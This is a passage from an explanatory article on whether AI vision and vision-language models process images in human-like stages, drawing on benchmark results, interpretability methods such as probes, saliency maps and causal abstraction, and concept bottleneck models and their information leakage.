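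Astra also estimated depth less accurately than specialist systems, with an error of 0.63 compared with 0.44, and its error in reconstructing a scene in three dimensions was about 2.3 times as large as theirs. These errors matter for building a robot, but they aren't very useful for comparing Astra with human vision. Most people can walk around a table without bumping into it, even though they couldn't give the distance to every point on it.

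Rasheed and colleagues found that Astra made better two-dimensional spatial judgements when it reasoned more, and counted better when it could use tools to point to each object before adding them up. Across the tasks they examined, more reasoning sometimes cost 13 times as much. People can usually see whether two lines are parallel without working it out, so a model with the same score may be reaching its answers differently.

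### Why the same model scores 83% and 28% at counting

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for the same model. GPT-6 Astra answered 65.6% of the 2,876 questions correctly, and only 27.5% of the counting questions. A question counted as correct if any of three attempts was right, so the model's accuracy on a single attempt would be lower.

Every question had to be easy for people. Three people answered each one, and the researchers kept it only if all three were right. They then removed questions that AI models already answered reliably.

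This last step can change a score greatly. If a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and researchers discard 800 of those 900, it has 100 correct answers out of 200, and its score falls from 90% to 50% although the model hasn't changed. The 27.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how often Astra miscounts things in ordinary pictures, but it does show that Astra still gets many counting questions wrong that people find easy.

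In one task, Astra had to count the rings that had the same colour as a marked ring. The correct answer was 106, and its three attempts were 56, 78 and 121. It called a picture of a panda made of zigzag stripes a cat twice and a tiger once. It also read the misspelled word "cirto" in a comic-style bubble as "Grito", Spanish for "shout". As with the five-legged puma, this last answer was what one would expect to find in the picture.

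Astra's other scores aren't neatly ordered by level. It got 89.9% for recognising shapes, 84.0% for tracing lines and 79.7% for judging mirror images, but 56.5% for relative orientation and 45.3% for reading out text. Some of these differences will again reflect which questions the researchers kept. Su and colleagues also note that a wrong answer may come from misunderstanding the question or reasoning badly, not only from faulty perception.

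The need to look at a picture repeatedly may explain some of the difficulty with counting. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with tasks such as following a rope through a tangle. In July 2026, the best model tested, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, while three people averaged 96.1%. Systems that could write and run their own image-processing code solved between 24.7% and 50.6%. In January, the best model had scored 49.7% on the visual puzzles of *BabyVision* (2026), and adults 94.1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*. Stronger models than those in either test now exist, so these results are more useful for identifying difficult kinds of task than for measuring the current gap.

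### Grouping and drawing

Seeing a whole in scattered parts is the central function of mid-level vision. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 12 kinds of image, such as words hidden in landscapes and animals drawn in keyboard characters. Eleven models, not including GPT-6 Astra, averaged 18.7%, compared with 66.4% for seven people. The same models named the animal in 78.4% of ordinary photographs.

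The average hides large differences between tasks. People found 82.9% of the hidden words, and the best model found 8.4%. But when the researchers reduced photographs of animals to sparse black and white patches, the models recognised 76.6% on average and people recognised 71.4%. To do this, a model has to combine many patches that mean nothing individually, so these models must have some ability to group.

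Some of the images also test knowledge, since naming the subject of an abstract portrait requires knowing who the person is. And because Pu and colleagues asked the models to describe each image in detail, a model that described the landscape but didn't mention the hidden word would fail, even if it could read the word. To allow for this, they gave three of the models the same 60 questions as two of the people. The models scored between 18% and 30%, while the people averaged 67%, so the request for a description can't explain most of the gap.

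Newer models weren't always better. GPT-4o recognised 47.4% of the animals drawn in keyboard characters, and GPT-5.5 recognised 0.9%, although both named about 80% of the animals in photographs. A stronger tendency to treat the characters as text is a more likely explanation than the loss of a stage of vision, although Pu and colleagues didn't test this.

*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy from how closely its grouping matches people's. It describes tests, based on published experiments, of *closure* (seeing an incomplete outline as a whole shape) and *similarity* (grouping things that look alike). More accurate models weren't generally more human-like. But the best commercial models agreed with people about shape at least as well as people agreed with one another, so some current models can group shapes in a human-like way, even if most don't.

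The most direct attempt to test models in the order of a theory of vision takes its plan from David Marr, a neuroscientist who described vision as progressing from edges to surfaces to objects. Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MarrBench*, had models look at an image and write a program to draw the answer, such as the outline of every object. The program had no access to the image, so it couldn't detect the edges itself. Here are the scores of the three best models on the four groups of tasks closest to Marr's order:

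| Tasks | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges and strokes | 75.7 | 65.5 | 76.1 |
| Grouping into regions and objects | 80.5 | 73.5 | 60.9 |
| Surfaces and light | 58.4 | 53.9 | 62.4 |
| Hidden structure, such as a wall behind furniture | 46.5 | 47.2 | 48.7 |

These models weren't especially weak at edges, although the clinical tests might have suggested they would be. If anything, the later tasks were harder for them. But most tasks used only one image, and each model attempted them once, so small differences mean little.

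All ten models in the study scored 14 to 36 points higher on getting the rough content right than on drawing it exactly. Tang and colleagues say they can't tell whether the models lost the detail when seeing the image, remembering it or writing the program. Even a person who sees a leaf clearly would struggle to type out the coordinates of its edge.

### What could explain the gaps?

The simplest explanation is that the models lack a stage that people have, and recognise objects without registering length or grouping lines into outlines. However, they are unlikely to be completely insensitive to outlines. A black silhouette of a bear contains little except its outline, so a model that names it must respond to the outline somehow.

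A weaker version is more plausible. The model may have learned to respond to the particular combination of curves that bears have, without a general way to measure or compare curves. It would then do well with bears and badly with two unfamiliar blobs, which is roughly what Tangtartharakul and Storrs found. People seem to have a more general ability, since they can compare unfamiliar shapes without training.

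Another possibility is that the model has the information but can't use it in its answer. The probe that found the puma's fifth leg in the output of image encoders is evidence for this in some open models. This problem could explain failures to compare lengths, because the model has to turn two measurements into the word "same" or "different". It is a less convincing explanation for the overlapping letters, because the model does say "A" when the A stands alone.

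Storrs suggests that the training data may be the cause. People who post a picture online usually write what it shows and rarely mention the length or position of the lines in it. A model trained on such captions therefore gets many examples of naming things and very few of comparing lines. Overlapping letters and abstract blobs are probably rare in the data too, so this explanation accounts for more of the results than the other two.

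If training data is the problem, models should improve once they get the right practice. GPT-6 Astra's human-level score in two-dimensional spatial reasoning fits this, but OpenAI might have achieved it by improving the model's reasoning or its image encoder instead. Counting fits less well, because models specially trained to count still made mistakes on Vo and colleagues' altered pictures. A model that practices on ordinary pictures may learn that pumas have four legs without learning to check how many legs each picture shows.

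The three explanations can all be true at once. A model whose training never required it to compare two lengths may not learn to do so, even if its image encoder registers both.

Researchers could distinguish these explanations better by changing one thing at a time. They might let the model point to the longer line instead of describing it, which would help if the difficulty is in finding the words. Or they could train it to compare one set of blobs and test it on a very different set. If it succeeds with the new blobs after a little training, it probably already had the visual information. If it succeeds only with the blobs from training, it has learned those shapes but still lacks the general ability.

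### From abilities to stages

Even a perfect set of test scores wouldn't establish the order in which a model processes visual information. If a model named every animal but failed every question about lines, it might still use lines to recognise the animals. The scores would show only that a model can recognise animals without being able to answer questions about lines. Similarly, cyclists stay upright by steering into a fall, but many couldn't tell you which way they steer.

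A perfect match with people would be just as inconclusive. Tangtartharakul and Storrs note that a model could solve many of the comparison tasks by writing code to measure the image. This would bring its scores closer to people's without making it see more as people do.

Test scores are more useful for checking the cues in an explanation. Suppose a model identifies an animal as a hare and gives the reason "its ears are longer than its head". The models of 2024 often got such length comparisons wrong, even for plain lines. An engineer could test whether the model can make this one by drawing two bars as long as the ears and the head and asking which is longer. If it can't tell with the bars but always gives a confident answer about the hare, its explanation may well come from learned facts about hares rather than from the image.

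## Can a stage inside a trained network be isolated and tested?

Researchers can't tell from a model's answers whether it uses lines to recognise animals, so they also record the numbers that each layer of the network produces for a picture. The best-known findings from these recordings look a lot like perceptual stages.

### Layers that look like stages

In 2014, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus traced the activity of units in an image network back to the pixels that caused it. Units in the second layer responded to corners and edges, those in the third to textures such as mesh, those in the fourth to parts such as dogs' faces, and those in the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards.

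In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues traced the connections between such units. They found a car unit that became active when window units were active in the upper part of its receptive field and wheel units were active in the lower part. This is better evidence of a stage than a list of what each layer responds to, because it shows how one unit depends on others. But the next layer spread the information about cars over several units that responded mainly to dogs.

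Both networks were convolutional, which partly explains the order. Each unit in such a network receives input from a small neighbourhood in the previous layer, so an early unit can't respond to a whole keyboard.

Vision transformers, which many current models use, don't have this limit. They cut the picture into patches, and every layer can combine information from any two patches, however far apart, so the first layer could compare a cat's ear with its tail. Each layer also adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, so fine detail can reach the last layer almost unchanged.

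In vision-language models, visual processing continues after the image encoder. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that the information needed to mark out objects builds up over the first two-thirds of the language model's layers and then drops steeply. At its peak, this information compares well with the output of strong encoders. An error that arises after the encoder, such as missing the puma's fifth leg, could therefore still be an error in seeing.

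In Sternberg's sense, a stage is a period of time given to one kind of operation. A layer is not a stage in this sense, because some of its units may respond to edges while others respond to faces, and a single operation may take several layers. Engineers also choose the number of layers, and doubling it from 12 to 24 doesn't double the number of perceptual stages.

A network's layers run in strict order, which is more than psychologists can establish for human perception, but they would run in the same order if the weights were random and the network recognised nothing. A claim about stages therefore has to say what the network calculates and where. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that recognises rectangles. Someone might claim that one part detects edges, another detects right angles, and a last part checks that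 there are four right angles, but each piece of that claim could be wrong.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map, like the one behind RexNet's coloured bar, is a common place to start. In the simplest kind, the importance of a pixel is how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. Suppose a model calculates its output from two pixels:

output = w₁ × first pixel + w₂ × second pixel

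If w₁ is 3 and w₂ is 0.5, the first pixel is six times as important as the second.

The weights hold everything a network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change when the weights change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether maps do. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either throughout the network or in single layers, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they compared maps from a network trained on the correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels, where a picture of a cat might be labeled "truck".

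The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that the popular methods guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps didn't depend on the weights or the training data. It doesn't list plain Grad-CAM, which RexNet uses, among the failures. A bad map can be hard to spot by eye, because a method that only detects edges will outline the cat in any photograph of one, and people may take the outline for a sensible explanation.

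One weakness of the test is that its result depends on the pictures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a version in which each picture contained two things, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape. Even guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network, and its maps for a random network looked different. A method that fails the original test can therefore still be informative in some settings.

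Passing the test is also weak evidence. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a vision transformer and found that the maps changed a lot when the model's weights were random. The paper says this suggests that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. But maps that changed arbitrarily with the weights would also have passed.

Even a completely faithful map couldn't show that a network has a selecting stage. Suppose the map highlights a cat's face. The network may have discarded the background in an early layer, or it may have processed the whole picture through every layer and given the background little weight. Only the first resembles selecting in the textbook sense, but the map could be the same in both cases.

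### Probes

Researchers can probe any layer of a network, as Vo and colleagues did with the output of image encoders to look for the puma's fifth leg. They record the layer's activity for many pictures, then train the probe to predict, for example, whether two circles touch. The usual kind is linear. It multiplies each number in the activity by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

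The h's are the layer's activity, and the probe's output is "touching" if the score is above zero. Researchers keep the probe this simple so that it has to use information the network has already computed.

Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, used probes to find out why vision-language models fail at very easy visual tasks. They tested two small open models, LLaVA-OneVision and Phi-3.5, then trained probes on the output of the models' image encoders:

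| Task | Chance | The two models | The two probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two circles touch or overlap? | 50% | 73.2% and 83.6% | 99.8% and 100% |
| Do two lines cross zero, one or two times? | 33.3% | 33.1% and 37.8% | 99.5% and 100% |

The models did little better than chance with the lines, although probes could recover almost everything needed for the right answer from the encoders' output. Probes did just as well after the next step, which converts that output into the form the language model receives. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues concluded that the language models had the information but failed to turn it into correct answers.

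The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the probe for circles was trained on 8,880 labelled pictures from that one task, while the models answered without such training. As with the puma's legs, the language model may never have learned to use the information in that form.

Two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision used the same image encoder, but the one with a much larger language model was far better at naming a circled letter in a word. This supports the view that the language part matters. The larger language model may have done some of the visual processing.

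A high score can also mean that the probe has learned the task instead of finding the answer in the network. Researchers have several ways to check this:

- *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes probes for the positions of points in a chart. The researchers tested them on combinations of coordinates that hadn't appeared in training, so memorising positions wouldn't help.
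- For *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), researchers retrained each probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers to see how well it would do by luck.
- In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), a more flexible probe beat the linear one by at most 0.02. This suggests that reading the information didn't take elaborate decoding.

A probe can score low even when the information is present. In the work on 3D reasoning, for instance, the probes used an average over all the patches in each picture, which can destroy information about where things are.

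Probes can give a rough order of events inside a network. For example, researchers might be able to read ear shape from the fourth layer but "cat" only from the ninth. Like the EEG evidence that individual objects become distinguishable before categories do, this order doesn't show that the later stage used the earlier one. The network may have identified the cat from its fur and never used the ears. If all the cats in the pictures have pointed ears, the probe for ears may even be detecting cats instead.

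### Removing and swapping activity

To find out whether a network uses a cue, researchers have to change the activity inside the network that seems to represent the cue. They can remove that activity or replace it with the activity the network produced for another input.

Suppose a network labels one recording as sad and another, much louder, as angry. A researcher runs the network on both, copies only the activity for loudness from the angry run into the sad run, and lets the network finish. If the label changes to angry, the copied activity can affect the label. This is a cleaner test than turning up the volume of the sad recording, which might change other things in the network.

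The difficulty is knowing which activity to copy. A network usually spreads a cue over many units, and the same units carry other information. Researchers therefore use software to search for a combination of units that produces the expected effect when swapped. The search can also find a combination that the network doesn't use.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found an example in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. A person carries a one from the units to the tens when adding 27 and 64, but not when adding 18 and 11. If the model has an internal "carry", copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer from 91 to 81. They searched the model's internal activity and found a small part where such swaps worked.

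Yet removing that part lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary sums only slightly, from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random parts of the same size left accuracy at about 99.1%.

Sutter and colleagues explain how activity that a model barely needs can control its answer. They use a nonsensical grammar rule in which a man takes "is" and a woman takes "are". In a simplified version with invented numbers, a model stores the subject's gender as g, with −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and the verb's form as n. It outputs "is" when n is negative and "are" when n is positive, regardless of g. For "the man next to the counter", both g and n are −1.

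The search can also describe the same activity with g and a new number, v = n − 2g, which here is −1 + 2 = 1. This loses no information, because n = v + 2g. But replacing the man's g with a woman's while leaving v at 1 changes n to 1 + 2 = 3, and the model outputs "are". Gender appears to control the verb only because the new description calculates n from g.

Sutter and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*. They found one for the nonsensical rule in a real language model, Pythia-1b, though there is no reason to expect the model to follow that rule. The same could happen with voices. A search might link activity that distinguishes loud voices to separate activity that controls the label, making it look as if the network used loudness.

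Removing a part of the network is a useful second check, but it can understate the part's role. Networks sometimes compensate for a missing part, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, so a small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the part was unused. The best evidence that a network uses a cue would be that swapping the cue changes the label as predicted, and that removing it lowers accuracy clearly more than removing random activity does.

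### Matching an algorithm to a network

A swap tests one cue at a time. *Causal abstraction* is a way of testing a whole step-by-step account. Researchers write down a simple algorithm, decide which activity in the network corresponds to each step, and make matching changes to both. The algorithm fits if

translation of (network after the change) = algorithm after the matching change

for every change they allow. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a common language for such explanations, and warns against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings.

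Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. One possible algorithm compares the objects in the first pair, does the same for the second pair, and then checks whether the two results agree.

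If the first pair is two diamonds and the second is a smiling face and a frowning one, the results are "same" and "different", so the answer is no. A researcher then changes the first result to "different", using activity from another example. The two results now agree, so the algorithm's answer becomes yes. If the network's answer also changes, and continues to match the algorithm's over many such swaps, the algorithm is a good description of how the network responds.

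Researchers had earlier found that a network trained on this task matched the algorithm. They couldn't find a separate set of units for each step, and saw the match only when they looked at combinations of units.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that, in the general form of the theory, a network and an algorithm can agree under such changes even if no one knows where the network represents each step. Locating the steps requires a stricter version, which assigns a separate group of the network's variables to each variable in the algorithm.

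### Many algorithms can fit one network

Matching an algorithm to a network can show how the network works only if no other algorithm matches too. Méloux and colleagues tested this on a network small enough that they could check nearly every possibility. It had two hidden layers of three units each and had learned *exclusive or*, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

There are several ways to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then accepts if only the first check is true. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then accepts if either check is true. Both algorithms always give the same answer, but they use different steps.

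Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms, and both matched the network perfectly, in a combined 159 different ways. They also started from the network instead and found 85 parts that could do the task alone. On average, they could interpret each part as a series of logical steps in about 536 ways.

Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations found by the second method rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one. Keeping only the simplest explanations also left more than one.

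These networks are tiny compared with a vision-language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models might behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. They still found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones.

The result resembles Townsend's proofs that serial and parallel models can produce the same response times. Townsend's problem came partly from observing only the system's behavior. Méloux and colleagues could see and change every unit but still couldn't identify a unique algorithm.

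Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved more generally, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, that any algorithm for a network's task matches the network perfectly under some translation between the two, if there is no limit on how complicated the translation can be. They assumed that the network does the task correctly, that no layer loses information about the input, that for any given answer every layer can be put into a state that leads to it, and that the algorithm's steps can be laid out over the layers. The set of possible inputs must also meet a technical condition, which ordinary text and images do.

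Roughly, this works because each layer still contains a full record of the input. A complicated enough translation can itself compute the algorithm's next step, which the explanation attributes to the network, and then find activity that makes the network give the right answer.

The researchers also showed that this can happen in practice, using sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". With a flexible translation, an algorithm for this task matched language models perfectly even when the models' weights were random and they couldn't do the task.

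A perfect match between a network and a staged explanation can therefore be no evidence that the network works in those stages. If any translation between network and algorithm is allowed, researchers could match a voice network to an algorithm that selects, organises and interprets, and also to one that guesses the emotion first and looks for cues afterwards.

### Restricting the translation

The obvious reply is to allow only simple translations. Most researchers use linear ones, which take a weighted sum of the units' activity. They usually argue that later layers can easily use information in this form, so a linear translation is less likely to perform computation that the network itself doesn't.

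Some results support preferring linear translations. In the experiments with names, they matched well only after the language model had been trained, and the match improved roughly as the model learned the task. Flexible translations matched well throughout, even before training. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive in 2025, but said they couldn't formally justify the preference.

The restriction isn't enough, because it still allows parasite features. The translation in the example of the man and the woman is linear, since it only subtracts twice one number from another. In 2026, Sutter and colleagues used translations only slightly more flexible than the standard choice, a rotation. They also proved that even rotations can produce parasite features under stricter conditions.

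Geiger and colleagues suggest judging a match by whether it helps predict what the network will do with new inputs. They accept that a network that matches the algorithm under any translation implements it in a minimal sense, because the match lets researchers control the network. But they don't think such a match always gives a good explanation. If a child compares pairs as the algorithm describes, she should also manage with arrows once she can tell up from down. A network that has learned the algorithm should likewise cope with new material.

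This standard can expose a bad match. Researchers fitted a flexible translation using one set of names, but it failed when they tested it on another, so it hadn't captured a general way of working out who received the mango.

Geiger and colleagues also adopt three conditions for saying that activity represents something: the activity carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the activity can be wrong. Researchers could test the last condition with voices by looking for quiet recordings that produce the internal activity normally caused by loud ones. If the network uses that activity as a measure of loudness, it should make mistakes such as labelling some of these quiet voices angry.

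How much the remaining uncertainty matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. An engineer may only want to know whether a quieter recording will get a different label, and two proposed algorithms that give the same answer are equally useful to her. Someone who claims that the network perceives in the same stages as a person needs to know which algorithm the network uses.

### Finding cues that people can name

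A staged explanation also needs steps that people can understand. Even if researchers find activity that affects the label, it may not correspond to anything as simple as "pointed ears".

Many researchers look for such cues with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They hope that each feature stands for one thing. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) examined whether the usual measures of success show that people can interpret these features in image models.

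The researchers adapted a test from research on language models. Software first describes each patch of a picture in words. A language model reads the descriptions for five pictures that strongly activate a feature, along with the feature's activity in each patch, and proposes what the feature responds to. A language model then uses that proposal to predict the feature's activity in other pictures. If the proposal is right, the predictions should match the real activity. The researchers checked this method in a study with people.

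The usual measures, such as how few features are active at once, didn't correlate with one another or with the new score. So a sparse autoencoder can score well on a standard measure without producing features that people understand. The new score can also mislead because it depends on the written descriptions. A feature for a subtle curve could score badly just because the descriptions don't mention the curve.

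This makes the "organise" stage hard to test in an ordinary network. Researchers can test whether a feature affects the label, but they have no agreed way to decide whether the feature counts as a cue.

### What can be tested in networks but not in people

Response times have no direct counterpart in a network of fixed depth. Blurring a photograph may slow a person down, but the network runs it through the same number of layers as a sharp one, so Sternberg's method of adding up delays can't be applied directly. A vision-language model may write a longer chain of reasoning about a blurred picture, but the length of that chain doesn't measure how long its encoder takes to process the image.

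Researchers could instead find the first layer at which a probe can identify the object, and test whether blurring the image shifts this to a later layer. This would show where the information becomes available, though not where the network starts to use it.

In other ways, networks are much easier to study. As Geiger and colleagues note, researchers can often observe and change them almost without limit, which nobody can do with a brain. Humphreys and Riddoch could study H.J.A. only after his stroke, and they could not choose which parts of his brain were damaged. A researcher can remove one part of a network, test the network on 10,000 pictures, restore the part exactly, and then remove another. She can also show the same picture again to a copy of the network, so that practice and memory don't affect the result.

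With most leading commercial models, though, outside researchers can only change the picture or the prompt and observe the answer, much as a psychologist does with a human subject.

### Which claims about stages can be tested?

With full access to a network, several claims that are hard to test in people become testable:

| Claim | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The network has information about ears before it has information about cats | Train probes for both on every layer, with controls | "Cat" is readable first, or both are readable from the same layer |
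| The network uses ear shape to recognise cats | Swap the activity for ear shape between pictures, and remove it | The label stays the same, or removal does no more harm than removing random activity |
| The network recognises cats only from its list of cues | Keep the activity for the cues fixed and change everything else | The label changes |
| The network selects a region and ignores the rest | After the supposed selection, change the activity for the other regions | The label changes |

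The first two claims are modest, and either could be true of a network that also recognises cats in other ways. The last two are closer to the textbook scheme, in which each step uses only the previous step's output. They are probably false of most ordinary vision transformers, because these carry earlier information forward and nothing in their design forces the label to depend only on nameable cues. Engineers can force this dependence by building a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts the cues and then predicts the label from them alone.

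Current methods can't test whether "select, organise, interpret" is the one correct description of a trained network. Researchers can reject the description if its predictions fail. If the predictions succeed, other algorithms may fit just as well. The case for this description then depends on how simple the translation between it and the network is, and how well it predicts the network's behaviour with new pictures.

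## Can a model be made to decide in stages?

Engineers who build stages into a system don't have to search for them afterwards. They have mainly tried two designs, concept bottleneck models and describe-then-answer models. Describe-then-answer models write down what an image shows, reason about it in words, and then give an answer.

### Two functions with a list between them

A concept bottleneck model has a function g, which turns the input into a score for each cue, and a function f, which turns those scores into a label:

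scores = g(input)

label = f(scores)

Engineers call the cues *concepts*. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tried the design on two tasks in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. In one, the model graded arthritis in knee x-rays from ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs. In the other, it identified 200 species of bird from 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the wings are black.

The list makes it easy to correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the x-ray, she can change that score, and f recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing the model's scores with the values radiologists had recorded. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

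The bottleneck reduced accuracy only slightly on these tasks. On the x-rays, the bottleneck models did about as well as an ordinary network, and one of them needed only a quarter of the training data. On the birds, they were wrong 20% to 24% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

The bottleneck models did better than an ordinary network when the background was misleading. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got 63% of the birds wrong, while the bottleneck models got 48% to 50% wrong. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so the concept appeared against many backgrounds in training, which made the background a poor clue to it.

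There are three ways to train such a model. In *independent* training, g learns to predict the concepts while f separately learns to choose labels from their true values. In *sequential* training, f learns from g's scores instead. In *joint* training, both learn together by minimising

error in the label + λ × error in the concepts

The number λ sets how much the concepts matter. When Koh and colleagues set it very low for the x-rays, correcting the concepts made the grades slightly worse. The function f apparently relied on something in the scores other than their intended meaning.

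### How a score can carry a secret

Suppose a jointly trained model distinguishes cats from foxes, and its score for "pointed ears" is 0.91 for every cat and 0.97 for every fox. Any score above 0.5 counts as "yes", so the model is right about every animal's ears. But f can learn to output "cat" for scores below 0.94 and "fox" for scores above it. The explanation "pointed ears: yes" is then true of both animals but doesn't show how the model told them apart.

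Correcting the score can also produce a wrong label. If someone confirms that a cat's ears are pointed by raising the score for pointed ears from 0.91 to 1, the label changes to "fox".

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure this kind of leakage as

leakage = (information the score gives about the label − information the true concept gives) ÷ total uncertainty about the label

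and count negative results as zero. With equal numbers of cats and foxes, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing that the ears are pointed gives 0 bits, because they are pointed in both animals, but the exact score gives the full 1 bit. Leakage is therefore (1 − 0) ÷ 1 = 1, the maximum. If the model passed on only "yes", it would be 0.

Researchers first demonstrated the problem with concepts that should have been useless. Mahinpei and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, discuss a model that must classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "4" and "5", when none of the digits is a 4 or a 5. The true value of both concepts is always "no", but graded scores can still help predict the answer. A 9 might look a little more like a 4 than an 8 does. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports high accuracy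 on other tasks where the concepts were uninformative by design. Accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, when researchers converted the scores to yes or no.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, returned to the knee x-rays and trained models that had only one of the ten concepts. The table gives the typical error in the grade:

| How the label was predicted | With one concept | With all ten |
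|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| From the true values of the concepts | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The jointly trained model did almost as well with one concept as with ten, and much better than is possible from that concept's true value alone. The score labelled as one feature of the knee must therefore have carried information about the rest of the knee. The other two training methods showed little sign of this, because in both, g learned the concepts without being trained to get the grade right.

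### Accuracy doesn't reveal leakage

A leaking model can score perfectly on every ordinary test. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple shapes, and both got every concept and every label right. They then replaced every concept score with its true value. One model did as well as a label function trained on the true values, while the other did 67 percentage points worse. Across eight datasets, models with more leakage tended to respond worse to such corrections, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84.

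Joint training encourages leakage most when the concepts leave out something important. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a tissue sample. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts. If the model picks up signs of spread, it can store them in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who then corrects the grade also unknowingly erases the information about the spread.

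Increasing λ reduces leakage, but Parisini and colleagues found that it never reached zero, and that very high values could prevent the model from learning the labels. A more drastic remedy is to give f only a yes or a no for each concept. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, compared three models of this kind with three that use graded scores or richer lists of numbers. The yes-or-no models leaked almost nothing, but some paid heavily for it:

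| Pictures | Ordinary network | Graded concepts | Yes-or-no concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 73% | 70–74% | 72–73% |
| Objects and animals (Pascal-Part) | 89% | 80–83% | 52–70% |
| Objects and animals (PartImageNet) | 77% | 71–75% | 9–10% |

PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 categories, and Alshami and colleagues report that even a model given the true value of every concept reaches only about 12% accuracy in labelling. The yes-or-no models therefore did nearly as well as their concepts allowed. The models with graded concepts identified the parts with 98% to 99% accuracy, but most of their 71% to 75% accuracy in labelling must have come from something other than whether each part was present. Their lists of parts would usually have misled anyone who read them as the reason for the label.

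A gap in the list of concepts is easier to notice in a yes-or-no model than in one with graded scores, because the yes-or-no model's accuracy collapses. Engineers can then add concepts until it recovers.

Another response is to accept that the list is incomplete and give f additional information straight from the input, as RexNet does with its embeddings. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that removing such a bypass can substantially reduce accuracy. A bypass can also make a leakage score misleadingly low. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design scored 0.0017 for leakage, compared with 0.05 to 0.11 for three others. It predicted the label from the image and not from its concepts, so the concepts carried no hidden information about the label.

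### Where do the cues come from?

Using yes-or-no concepts and independent training together nearly guarantees that the label depends only on the listed cues, but the model may still infer those cues from irrelevant parts of the picture.

The bird data lets a model take a shortcut. Koh and colleagues cleaned up inconsistent records by giving every bird of a species the same concepts. If most crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow as having black wings. A model could therefore do well on the concepts by recognising a crow and giving the standard list for crows.

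Alshami and colleagues tested bird models on artificial pictures in which one feature had been swapped for another. The models detected the new feature only 28% to 34% of the time, worse than chance. This suggests that they had memorised a list of features for each species, much as vision-language models report four legs on a five-legged puma. For such a model, the explanation "black wings, black beak, therefore crow" describes f faithfully but leaves out that g has already done something like interpreting the bird as a crow.

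Saliency maps support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. For the birds, at most about 40% of the importance fell on the part named in the concept. The figure rose to 53–68% with Guided Grad-CAM, one of the methods that failed the test with random weights. The low scores may therefore be due to the mapping method as much as to the model.

### Putting the stages into words

Vision-language models allow more flexible stages because they can describe anything they have words for. Developers have trained some, such as LLaVA-CoT, to describe an image, reason about it and then answer. Others do this when prompted.

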